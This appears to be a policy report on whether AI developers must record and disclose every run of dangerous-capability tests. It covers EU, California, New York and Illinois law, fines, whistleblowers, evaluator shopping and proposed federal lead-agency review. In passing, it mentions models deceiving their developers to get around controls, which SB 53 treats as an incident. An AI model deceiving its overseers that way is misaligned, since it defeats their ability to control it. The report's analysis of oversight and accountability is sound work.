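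Some transcripts are dangerous to keep or share. A successful run of a biological weapons test may contain usable instructions, and a collection of many such runs would be a target for thieves. The developer should keep those files on a restricted system, where a few cleared auditors can read them on site and check them against the hashes held outside the company. If the developer has to delete a file, it should add a separate entry to the record explaining why, because the remaining hash can't show what the file contained.

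A complete record could also expose trade secrets, since the prompts, the number of snapshots and the timing of runs could all help a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge between them. They suggest safeguards used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and access only to the information each person needs. Brundage and colleagues add "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. The developer can use these safeguards without hiding the number of runs.

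The audit is likely to cost much more than the log. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a moderate one $1 million or more, and continuous monitoring several million dollars a year. Those audits cover much more than a company's test log, so checking the log alone should be cheaper, but it could still be a large expense for a small company.

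A small developer could keep a complete log without much extra work. AISI's Inspect, a free testing program, already records runs, so the developer would mainly have to seal the records and send the hashes to someone else. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access for outside evaluators might be enough for minor updates and low-risk models, and the same could apply to audits of the log. A small developer would have only occasional spot checks, with a full audit if its model came close to a threshold.

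## What current laws require developers to record and disclose

Suppose a developer runs a hacking test on a model five times. The model scores above the safety threshold in the first four runs and below it in the fifth, and the developer publishes only the fifth score. Whether this breaks the law depends on where the developer offers the model. In the United States, it depends mostly on whether a true statement about one run counts as misleading.

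None of the laws in the table requires an attempt log. The EU comes closest to requiring the developer to report all five results, and Illinois will be the first US state to require an outside audit that might find them.

| Law | What companies file or publish | Who receives it | How long they keep records | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model report, serious incident reports | AI Office | Ten years for evaluation documents, five for incident records | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
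| California SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency report, quarterly summaries on internal use, incident reports | The public; Office of Emergency Services for the last two | Five years, for redacted text only | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing from developers; auditors file registrations and reports on their methods | Government Operations Agency | Ten years for audit reports and supporting documents | Removal from the register | Registration compulsory from January 2029 |
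| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, plus an ownership statement | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Five years, for redacted text only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly audit report | The public; the state emergency agency and attorney general | Audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

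### The EU asks for all relevant results

*Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that the AI Act's safety duties apply to companies that used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. These companies must keep technical documents describing how they tested the model and what they found, and give them to the AI Office on request.

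OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which requires them to send the AI Office a model report before they put a model on the market. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, which include loss of control and help with weapons or cyberattacks. It must also explain how the developer ran and scored each test and how it elicited the model's capabilities.

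Four failing scores on a hacking test are clearly relevant, so leaving them out would probably breach the Code. The developer's best defence would be that the first four runs were exploratory or faulty. The Code doesn't require developers to declare beforehand which runs will count, so the AI Office would have to assess that defence from whatever records the developer kept.

The model report alone wouldn't reveal the missing runs. It includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but samples from a fifth run don't show whether there were four earlier ones. The AI Office would have to ask for more information, and signatories must keep their evaluation documents for ten years after release in case it does.

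An outside evaluator might also notice that the model report leaves out earlier results. The Code requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators for a new model unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. Kodama and Chen list "prior results" among the documents those evaluators may need, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with the model. An evaluator who sees four earlier scores could ask why the report has only one. But under the Code, evaluators' access depends on what is appropriate for the risk assessment, so a developer could argue that they didn't need the old scores.

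The Code is voluntary, and the Commission can't fine a company merely for departing from it. But a signatory that departs from it loses its simplest way to show that it complies with the Act. Meta didn't sign, so it has to show compliance in other ways. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies that haven't signed may receive more requests for information.

The Commission can fine a company for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to those requests, as well as for breaking the Act's main duties. If the AI Office asked how many times the developer had run the hacking test and the developer answered "once", the Commission would need only that answer and proof of the other runs to impose a fine, without settling whether the original report was misleading.

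The public is less likely to find out, because signatories have to publish a summary of the model report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Without a summary, outside researchers may have nothing to compare with the system card.

### California relies on summaries

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its stricter duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. This report can be part of the system card.

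SB 53 doesn't require the developer to state the number of runs or keep the test data. The developer could describe its hacking test in one sentence, give only the fifth score and argue that it had summarised the assessment. If it redacts part of a published document, it must keep the original text for five years, but that won't preserve a record of the four failed runs if the document never included them.

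A failed test also doesn't trigger the duty to report incidents. Under the law, most kinds of critical safety incident count only if somebody has died or suffered harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but this doesn't count if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

However, a large developer has to follow its own framework, and California can penalise it if it doesn't. If the developer promises in its framework that an internal panel will see every score above the threshold, it breaks the law by hiding four of them, even if its published report is accurate. The state can enforce much less if the developer promises only to "consider relevant results". The law therefore gives developers a reason to make vague promises, which were already common in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored.

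The Office of Emergency Services might notice an inconsistency through another filing. Large developers must send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If a summary in March mentioned a strong hacking score and the system card for the same model gave a weak one in May, the office could ask what had changed. It would notice the difference this way only if the developer had used the model internally, assessed the catastrophic risk of that use and included the score in its summary.

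Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves the state dependent on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was campaigning against making SB 53 the national standard, so it had reason to emphasise the law's weaknesses.

Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing the law, is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies have the power to check their claims. But the report says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another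 has joined Anthropic.

The campaign group's description is more accurate for hidden test runs. The attorney general can demand documents in an investigation but needs a reason to open one, and a system card with one good score doesn't provide that reason.

### California's new rules for auditors

Governor Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026. CBS News's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* says they are meant to prevent AI companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, despite the headline. SB 813 states this explicitly in the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

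SB 813 lets auditors apply to the state to become "independent verification organisations". They have to show expertise in assessing AI risks and can't accept a fee that depends on their findings. The state can consider failures to keep adequate records when deciding whether to suspend or remove an organisation.

California's AB 1405 sets rules for anyone who audits an AI developer's compliance with state law. From 1 January 2029, these auditors must register with the Government Operations Agency. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Each report must address whether the developer followed its internal safety standards and describe the audit's limits.

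An auditor who examined the hacking test might therefore keep evidence of the four failed runs for longer than SB 53 requires the developer to keep any records. But a developer that knows about those runs can choose not to hire an auditor. SB 813 gives it one reason to hire one, because a court hearing a claim that a model caused harm can consider a past audit. That could help a careful developer, but an audit that found four hidden failures would help the plaintiff.

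Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward to 2027. In the order, he also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verification organisations inside frontier developers and having them check frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Those checks would address the main gap in SB 53, but the order doesn't require developers to undergo them.

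### New York dropped its duty to keep test records

The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 came closer to requiring a test log than the version that will take effect. It would have required large developers to record the tests they used to assess a model, and the results, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

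Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that removed that duty. She had agreed changes with the legislature when she signed the Act, because she thought its obligations weren't specific enough. The amendments bring the Act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the whole original article with one that has no duty to keep repeatable test records. Older summaries of the Act, including one on the legal news site JD Supra, still describe the duty.

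Even the original duty might not have caught the five-run case, because it covered tests and results "used" to assess the model, and a developer could claim that it hadn't used the four runs it discarded. But the developer would have had to keep the exact procedure for the fifth run, so an investigator could have repeated the test and seen how often the model passed. Under the new text, an investigator may have neither the procedure nor the earlier results.

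The remaining requirements in New York's law are similar to those in California's SB 53, with a few differences that could matter. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles risks, while California requires only a description of how it approaches them. A more detailed framework contains more promises that the state can enforce. New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Neither state counts a failed test as an incident.

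New York could also restore some of the requirements it removed. An office within the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could require every transparency report to state how many times the developer ran each test and how many runs the report leaves out. It is less clear whether the office could also bring back a long-term duty to keep test data, because the provision lists reporting and publication but not record-keeping.

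When the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a large developer will also have to file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so it won't help anyone find a missing evaluation run.

### Illinois will require a yearly audit

Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law goes significantly further than California's and New York's because it requires an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of its other duties resemble New York's. Some of the Illinois duties start on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

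Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. That section also bans false or misleading statements, so an auditor who learned about the four failed runs would have to consider whether the published score was misleading, as well as whether the developer had followed its framework.

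The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

These powers make discovery more likely, but the Act doesn't require the developer to keep records of its test runs. If the developer deleted the records of the four failures, discovery would depend on the auditor noticing that something was missing. A careful auditor could report the lack of records as a weakness, since the report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat any tests or compare the results with computing records, so a less careful auditor could read the framework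 and the system card, interview a few managers and find nothing wrong.

The developer also chooses the auditor and can switch to another the next year. It doesn't have to disclose which firms it approached, so it could shop for a favorable evaluator.

Within 30 days of receiving an audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. But audits happen only once a year, so the report on a model's tests could arrive many months after the model is released, when the developer may have already replaced it.

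### When a true statement misleads

California, New York and Illinois all prohibit a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also can't make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the California law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. New York and Illinois have the same exception.

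The rule clearly covers lies about testing. It is harder to apply to a report that gives one true score and leaves out four others. The table shows how the rule would likely apply to several statements the developer might make after the five runs.

| Published statement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "The model scored below the threshold in every run." | False |
| "We ran the test once, and the model scored below the threshold." | False |
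| "The model scored below the threshold." | True of the fifth run, but probably misleading |
| "We judge that the model is below the threshold." | Misleading if the developer had no reasonable basis for that judgment |
| No mention of the test | Probably not a false statement, but possibly an inadequate summary |

Developers are most likely to publish the third statement. The laws prohibit misleading statements as well as false ones, which suggests that a literally true statement can still break the rule. Readers will normally assume that a single score fairly represents the testing. The omission is also material, because the four missing fails reverse the conclusion, as they did in the earlier calculation of what a regulator can infer from one pass.

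A developer would reply that it never claimed to have reported every run. US securities law is more explicit about a similar problem, because its main anti-fraud rule prohibits leaving out a fact needed to keep a statement from being misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that this rule covers half-truths but not pure silence. Reporting only the fifth run looks like a half-truth, while leaving the whole test out of the system card looks more like silence. The state AI laws don't have the securities rule's wording on omissions, so a court would have to decide whether the word "misleading" is enough to cover them.

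The good faith exception protects some repeated tests better than others. In the earlier example, staff who began 90% sure that the model was safe could still reasonably think so after one fail and one pass. Saying so publicly might be reasonable, though leaving out the failure would be harder to defend. After four fails and one pass, the same staff should put the odds at almost 400 to 1 that the model was unsafe. The exception requires a statement to be reasonable as well as sincere, so a sincere belief that the first four runs were flukes would not be enough.

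The rule works less well against a weak test. If the developer switched to a poorer prompt before the fifth run, it could say that it had improved the test and the old scores were now meaningless. The state would then have to prove that the new prompt was worse and that the developer had no reasonable grounds for preferring it.

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but the civil penalties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller developer that hid four failures could break the rule without risking a fine under these laws.

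### State fines are smaller than the cost of reporting

The fines are too low to make disclosure the cheaper choice in the earlier example, where publishing a bad result cost a developer $4 million. A first violation in California costs at most $1 million, so the developer would save money by hiding runs even if the state were certain to discover them. First violations in California, New York and Illinois together would cost at most $3 million.

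California's bill originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million, but the legislature reduced the limit to $1 million before passing it. At the original limit, reporting would have been cheaper than not reporting whenever the chance of detection was above 40%. New York also lowered its fines from those first proposed, as MultiState reports in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

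Total fines could exceed these limits, because the limits apply to each violation. A developer that repeated the same misleading claim in several documents might have committed several violations, and breaking its framework could be another. A fine could also damage the developer's reputation or encourage lawsuits over any harm the model caused. But none of the three states' laws gives private citizens a new right to sue, so enforcement depends on each state's attorney general.

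The EU's limit is much higher for a large company. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $600 million. If reporting a result would cost it $4 million, reporting would be cheaper than hiding the result as long as the chance of being caught and fined the maximum was above about 0.7%. If a failed test meant a 30-day delay worth $30 million, that chance would have to be above 5%. Both thresholds would be higher if the developer expected a smaller fine, since the Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum.

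### Employees who saw the failed runs

No regulator will automatically learn of the four failures, so an employee is the most likely source of evidence about them. California protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to investigate. These staff should include many of the people who run dangerous-capability tests.

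The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. This standard makes misleading omissions easier to report. An engineer who knows that the company published one score and withheld four could reasonably believe this was misleading, and report it, even if a judge later disagreed.

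California's general labour law also protects other employees who report suspected violations to a government agency, as Kodama and Chen point out. But the legislature removed contractors from SB 53's special protections before passing the bill. If an outside contractor ran the first four tests, the people who knew most about them might have less protection than the developer's own employees.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Such a report could help correct an honest mistake before release, but the channel is a weaker safeguard if the managers who receive the report approved the omission. California's attorney general will publish an annual report on whistleblower disclosures, using only anonymous, combined information.

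Illinois has similar protections and also lets staff report to its emergency agency. SB 315 amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith reports of violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). New York left whistleblower protection out of the final RAISE Act, so employees there must rely on more general laws.

In the EU, staff can report through the AI Office's online tool. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, but only for employees whose contracts come under EU law. Many of the engineers who test frontier models work in the United States. Signatories to the Code have promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. That promise would cover those engineers too, but it is harder for an employee to enforce than a legal right because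 the Code is voluntary.

Whistleblowing becomes less likely when fewer people know about the runs. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 10% chance of reporting the runs. The chance that at least one person reports them is then 41% if five people know, compared with 10% if only one does. A developer could limit who knows by running the test automatically and showing the results to two managers. Even at 41%, the expected fine for a first violation in California would be at most $410,000, about a tenth of the cost of publishing the bad result in the example.

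### Enforcement by December 2026

By December 2026, only SB 53 and the EU rules could have led to a penalty against a developer for the five-run case. New York's and Illinois's laws hadn't taken effect, and California's two audit laws don't require developers to do anything. SB 53 had been in effect for 11 months, and the Commission was due to begin enforcing the EU's duties in August, four months earlier.

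The courts have not had enough time to settle what counts as a misleading account of a safety test. *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November, still describes California as at the beginning of implementation. The state has not yet settled, for example, which companies the rules should cover or how detailed their frameworks should be. The level of detail could determine whether hiding a failed run is a clear breach. If a company's framework promised to report every run, the attorney general could bring a case over a hidden one without first proving that a true statement was misleading.

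A regulator can act only on omissions it discovers, so a low number of penalties wouldn't show that developers were reporting every run. The reports that New York must publish from 2028 and Illinois from 2029 will also reveal little about unreported runs, because they will cover critical safety incidents, and a model doesn't cause such an incident by failing a test four times before release.

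## How review by a lead agency would work

A lead agency runs a review on behalf of all the government agencies with a stake in it. US environmental law has used lead agencies since the 1970s. A pipeline company, for instance, may need decisions from several federal agencies if its route crosses a river, a national forest and the habitat of a protected species. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, one agency sets the schedule, asks the others to contribute what they know, and prepares a single environmental document. The others still decide on their own permits, but they work from the same document. In 2023, Congress wrote the role into the Act and listed criteria for choosing the lead agency, including its expertise and its power to approve the project.

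AI developers could soon face several federal reviewers without a lead agency. One bill would have the National Security Agency review models before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes another that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of dangerous systems. A third would create a new office in the Department of Commerce. Senator Mark Warner wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead the testing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

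Suppose the developer whose model solved 21 hacking tasks on Monday and 18 on Friday had to answer to two of these agencies. One asks for the highest score so far and gets the 21. The other asks for the latest score and gets the 18, which is below the threshold of 20. Both answers are true, and neither agency learns of the discrepancy unless they compare answers. With a lead agency, the developer files its record once and every other agency reads that file. If one of them asks a further question, the answer goes into the file too.

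A federal lead agency couldn't replace the EU's AI Office or the state bodies that receive their own filings. But the developer could give all these regulators the same cryptographic hash of its attempt log, so any two could check whether their extracts came from the same record.

### From filing to appeal

No US agency yet runs a full review of this kind for AI models, though parts of it appear in the bills before Congress. To start a review, the developer would file its complete attempt log, its test plans and a draft system card, and give the agency access to the snapshot proposed for release. A named company officer would certify that the record is complete. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of policy recommendations published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes a related duty for developers to certify each year that they have followed their safety frameworks, with civil penalties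 for material misrepresentation.

Agency staff would then check that the record is complete before judging the model. They would look for gaps in the run numbers, compare the hashes with those held outside the company, and make sure that every run has a recorded ending. Software could do most of this in a day. The review period should start only when the record passes this check. Otherwise, a developer could file half of it and wait for the time to run out. US merger review has a similar safeguard. If the government asks the merging companies for more documents, the waiting period can't end until some time after they supply them.

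Next, the agency would run its own test on tasks the developer has never seen. In the earlier example with a pass mark of 18%, an unsafe model had a 69% chance of at least one pass in five private runs. The same model would have only about a 1.4% chance of passing an agency test of 250 new tasks, however often the developer had tested it in private. But a developer could re-test through the agency by withdrawing a failing model, changing very little and filing again. Five filings would raise the chance of at least one pass to about 7%. Withdrawn filings should therefore stay on the record, and each new one should explain what has changed.

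The agency should also test any earlier snapshot that failed. In the sample log, the developer's snapshot A failed with an average of 20.4 tasks, and the retrained snapshot B passed with 11.6. Suppose the agency runs both on 50 tasks of its own, and A averages 20.6 while B averages 17.8. B is still under the threshold, but its average is well above the roughly 12 that the agency expected from the log.

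The agency would then question the engineers. They might explain that the retraining data and both of the developer's task sets used programs written in C, while many of the agency's tasks used other languages. In that case, the developer would have been honest and its log complete, but the repair would have covered fewer cases than it appeared to. The answers would go into the file, and a false answer would carry a separate penalty.

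The agency should make separate findings about the record and the model, because a model's safety doesn't depend on whether its record is complete. Here it would find that the record is complete but doesn't show that snapshot B is below the threshold, since a different set of 50 tasks could easily have moved the average by two or more.

The remedy would depend on what the agency found. A developer that lost a file by accident could correct the record, and one whose test was weak could repeat it with better elicitation. For snapshot B, the developer could repair the model further or release it with the safeguards required above the threshold. A developer that had hidden a run would pay a penalty, and the agency could insist on supervising its later tests.

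Finally, the developer could appeal, for example by arguing that the agency's tasks were faulty. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, sets a quick procedure for appealing emergency orders that suspend a model. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and show that adequate evidence supports the order. A federal court in Washington can then review a final order.

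The bill also makes it hard for a developer to keep appealing an order until an appeal succeeds. A developer can apply to have the order lifted, but the secretary can summarily reject a second application that doesn't rest largely on new facts. By default, an order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer couldn't escape the order by training the model a little more and renaming it.

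### Voluntary testing so far

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed its first voluntary testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave CAISI access to major new models before and after release. CAISI also works with Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

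In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to design a broader voluntary scheme. According to MeriTalk, developers will be able to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that the scheme doesn't authorise compulsory licences, preclearance or permits.

Thirty days would be a big improvement on the week or less that AISI and Apollo Research each had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But access to a model doesn't reveal its test history. Government testers could find that a model exceeds a threshold without learning that the developer had already seen the same result. A developer that expected a bad result could also decline to take part.

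The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. An external auditor could look for missing runs, but the accord couldn't be legally enforced against a company that gave its auditor an incomplete log.

### The federal proposals

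OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would publish CAISI's findings along with its own response. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reproduces the blueprint with comments on each provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and concludes that the evaluation, though described as mandatory, would be closer to advisory.

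Under Anthropic's framework, an agency would review a developer's system cards, risk reports and independent evaluations. The agency could act if any of these were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the risk assessment or evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. It could impose remedies ranging from fines to a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options for policymakers rather than as a single recommendation.

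The company has since turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes much narrower powers than the framework's. The government could block a model only if the model could foreseeably cause a disaster in the near term, with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The disaster would have to result from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over the model. The Commerce Department would also need an order from a federal judge. As described, the bill wouldn't let the government block a model just because the company hid failed runs, whereas the framework would let an agency block further releases because an evaluator hadn't had enough access.

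The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge. Its strictest duties would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their risk management continuously. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but developers wouldn't need a review before releasing a model.

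The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require review by a lead agency. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which MeriTalk summarised in October, calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts, and for independent audits before release.

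| Proposal | Who reviews | What the developer provides | Power to block | Deadline, and what happens if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Model access, public safety framework and transparency reports | None | Set by law; the developer may release |
| Anthropic's framework | A government agency, relying on independent evaluators | System cards, risk reports every six months, incident reports | Fines and bans on releases, possibly only through a court | None for the agency's review |
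| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department and registered evaluators | Safety plans, public reports on new models, incident reports | Only through a federal judge | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours; no review deadline described |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Under secretary of commerce and licensed verifiers | Transparency report, with an unredacted copy for the agency if the public one has redactions | Commerce secretary can suspend a model | No review before release; suspensions lapse after 45 days, or 90 if final and not renewed |
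| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Model access and information on training, safety tests and deployment plans | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | 30 days, plus a possible 30; the developer may release |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and independent testers, under NIST standards | Material risks, incidents, access for testers and auditors | Audit required before release; enforcement not described | Not described |

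None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Trahan was instead rewriting the bill and might proceed without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would add requirements to disclose and audit the role AI systems play in building their successors. It would also let states keep stricter laws, though Trahan had released only an outline by late November, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

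Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January will expire. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Would developers have to disclose failed runs?

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the published descriptions of the other proposals mention individual test runs. The bill comes fairly close, because it requires a developer's transparency report to cover "each assessment of catastrophic risk" made under its framework, and the results of each. A developer that repeats a test has to publish every score if each run counts as a separate assessment, but it may be able to publish only the overall conclusion if it can treat a month of testing as one assessment.

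This is harder to predict because the bill defines "assessment" as a review by a licensed verifier. Read literally, that definition would exclude the developer's own tests from the transparency report. A court would probably reject that reading, since smaller developers must also publish the report and don't have to hire verifiers. But Congress could easily prevent the dispute by requiring the report to include the result of every confirmatory run and a summary of the exploratory ones. The under secretary might be able to require this without Congress, because the bill lets that office set the format of reports.

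The bill also forbids a developer from knowingly conveying "a false impression" in the report. This wording covers a report that shows one passing score and hides four fails more clearly than the state laws' ban on misleading statements does, though the government would have to prove that the developer acted knowingly. The maximum fine is $1 million for each day a violation continues. In the earlier example, where disclosing a bad result cost $4 million and the chance of detection was 10%, the penalty had to exceed $40 million. Fines for a misleading report would reach that level after about 40 days online, if a court counted every day and imposed the maximum.

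For the largest developers, the verifier is more likely than the transparency report to reveal hidden runs. The verifier can ask for any records it reasonably needs and must certify that its report omits no material information. It must also send the report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't have an unwelcome finding removed before the government sees it. But the bill doesn't require developers to keep a log of test attempts, so the verifier may have no record of some runs to inspect.

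Anthropic's framework requires only a summary of test results in the system card, but it sets a stricter standard for risk reports. Someone reading a risk report should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone with all of the developer's information. A report that left out four fails would clearly miss that standard, but an evaluator would need the full record to notice the omission. The framework entitles evaluators to unredacted reports, the models and reasonable answers to questions, but it doesn't explicitly entitle them to test logs.

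Under the American AI Security Act, developers would have to give the NSA information about their safety tests. The Commerce Department would probably decide by regulation whether that includes every test run. Lieu's shutdown bill would add little, because it covers only incidents outside structured testing.

### Who picks the evaluator?

Several of these proposals depend on outside evaluators, which allows evaluator shopping. Suppose five firms are qualified, and four would each wrongly pass a certain unsafe model 20% of the time, while the fifth would do so 60% of the time. A developer that knows which firm is lenient can hire it and get a 60% chance of a false pass. If the developer can secretly hire all five and publish only the most favorable result, the chance rises to 84%, assuming the firms' errors are independent. If the agency picks one firm at random, the chance is 28%.

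Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. Random assignment gives evaluators less reason to be lenient to win business. Disclosure didn't prevent such leniency among credit rating agencies. Ratings based on public reasoning could reward good writing over good testing, though. A lead agency that runs its own tests could also rate evaluators on accuracy, by checking how often they missed something it later found.

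Evaluators who depend on their clients for money risk losing their next contract if they write a harsh report. Pooled funding addresses this by having developers pay into a common fund, which then pays the evaluators. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar set of measures on auditors who measure factory pollution. They randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had other technicians recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment or pooled funding would achieve alone.

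The FRONTIER Act relies on licensing verifiers instead. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry. The under secretary must revoke a firm's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the firm warned of the problem and the developer ignored it. This gives verifiers a good reason to be careful, but a developer can still choose the most lenient licensed firm, and the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The under secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, and could considerably reduce shopping for lenient verifiers by giving that job to a different firm.

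### Assessors inside the company

An assessor who works inside the company can see a failed run when it happens, before anyone decides whether to report it. OpenAI's agreement with four outside organisations, announced in November 2026, creates such roles, and California has asked for recommendations on placing verification organisations inside frontier developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers' assessment would be continuous, though they wouldn't have to work inside the company. They would also have to warn the government within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

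Embedded assessors would be most useful for checking that the log is complete and accurate, since they can't watch every run at a company that produces hundreds of thousands of them. An assessor could choose a run at random while it was in progress, confirm that it had an entry, and check that entry again when the developer filed its record. Assessors could also hear in casual conversation about a bad score that no document review would reveal.

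The same closeness can make assessors reluctant to embarrass people they work with every day. US bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and they rotate staff partly for this reason. An AI assessor should move to another company after a year or two, and the lead agency or a pooled fund should pay the assessor's salary. Agreements like OpenAI's also need a way for findings to reach the government. Apollo's terms prevent OpenAI from removing a finding because it is unfavourable, but a company can still replace its assessor when a voluntary agreement ends.

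### Too few staff, and what happens at the deadline

The most practical objection to a lead agency is that the government may not have enough experts. Khan estimates that the draft preceding the FRONTIER Act implied funding of about $100 million a year. Running the tests is comparatively cheap, and she argues that the main constraints would be finding specialists, whom AI companies can pay more, and computers secure enough for classified work.

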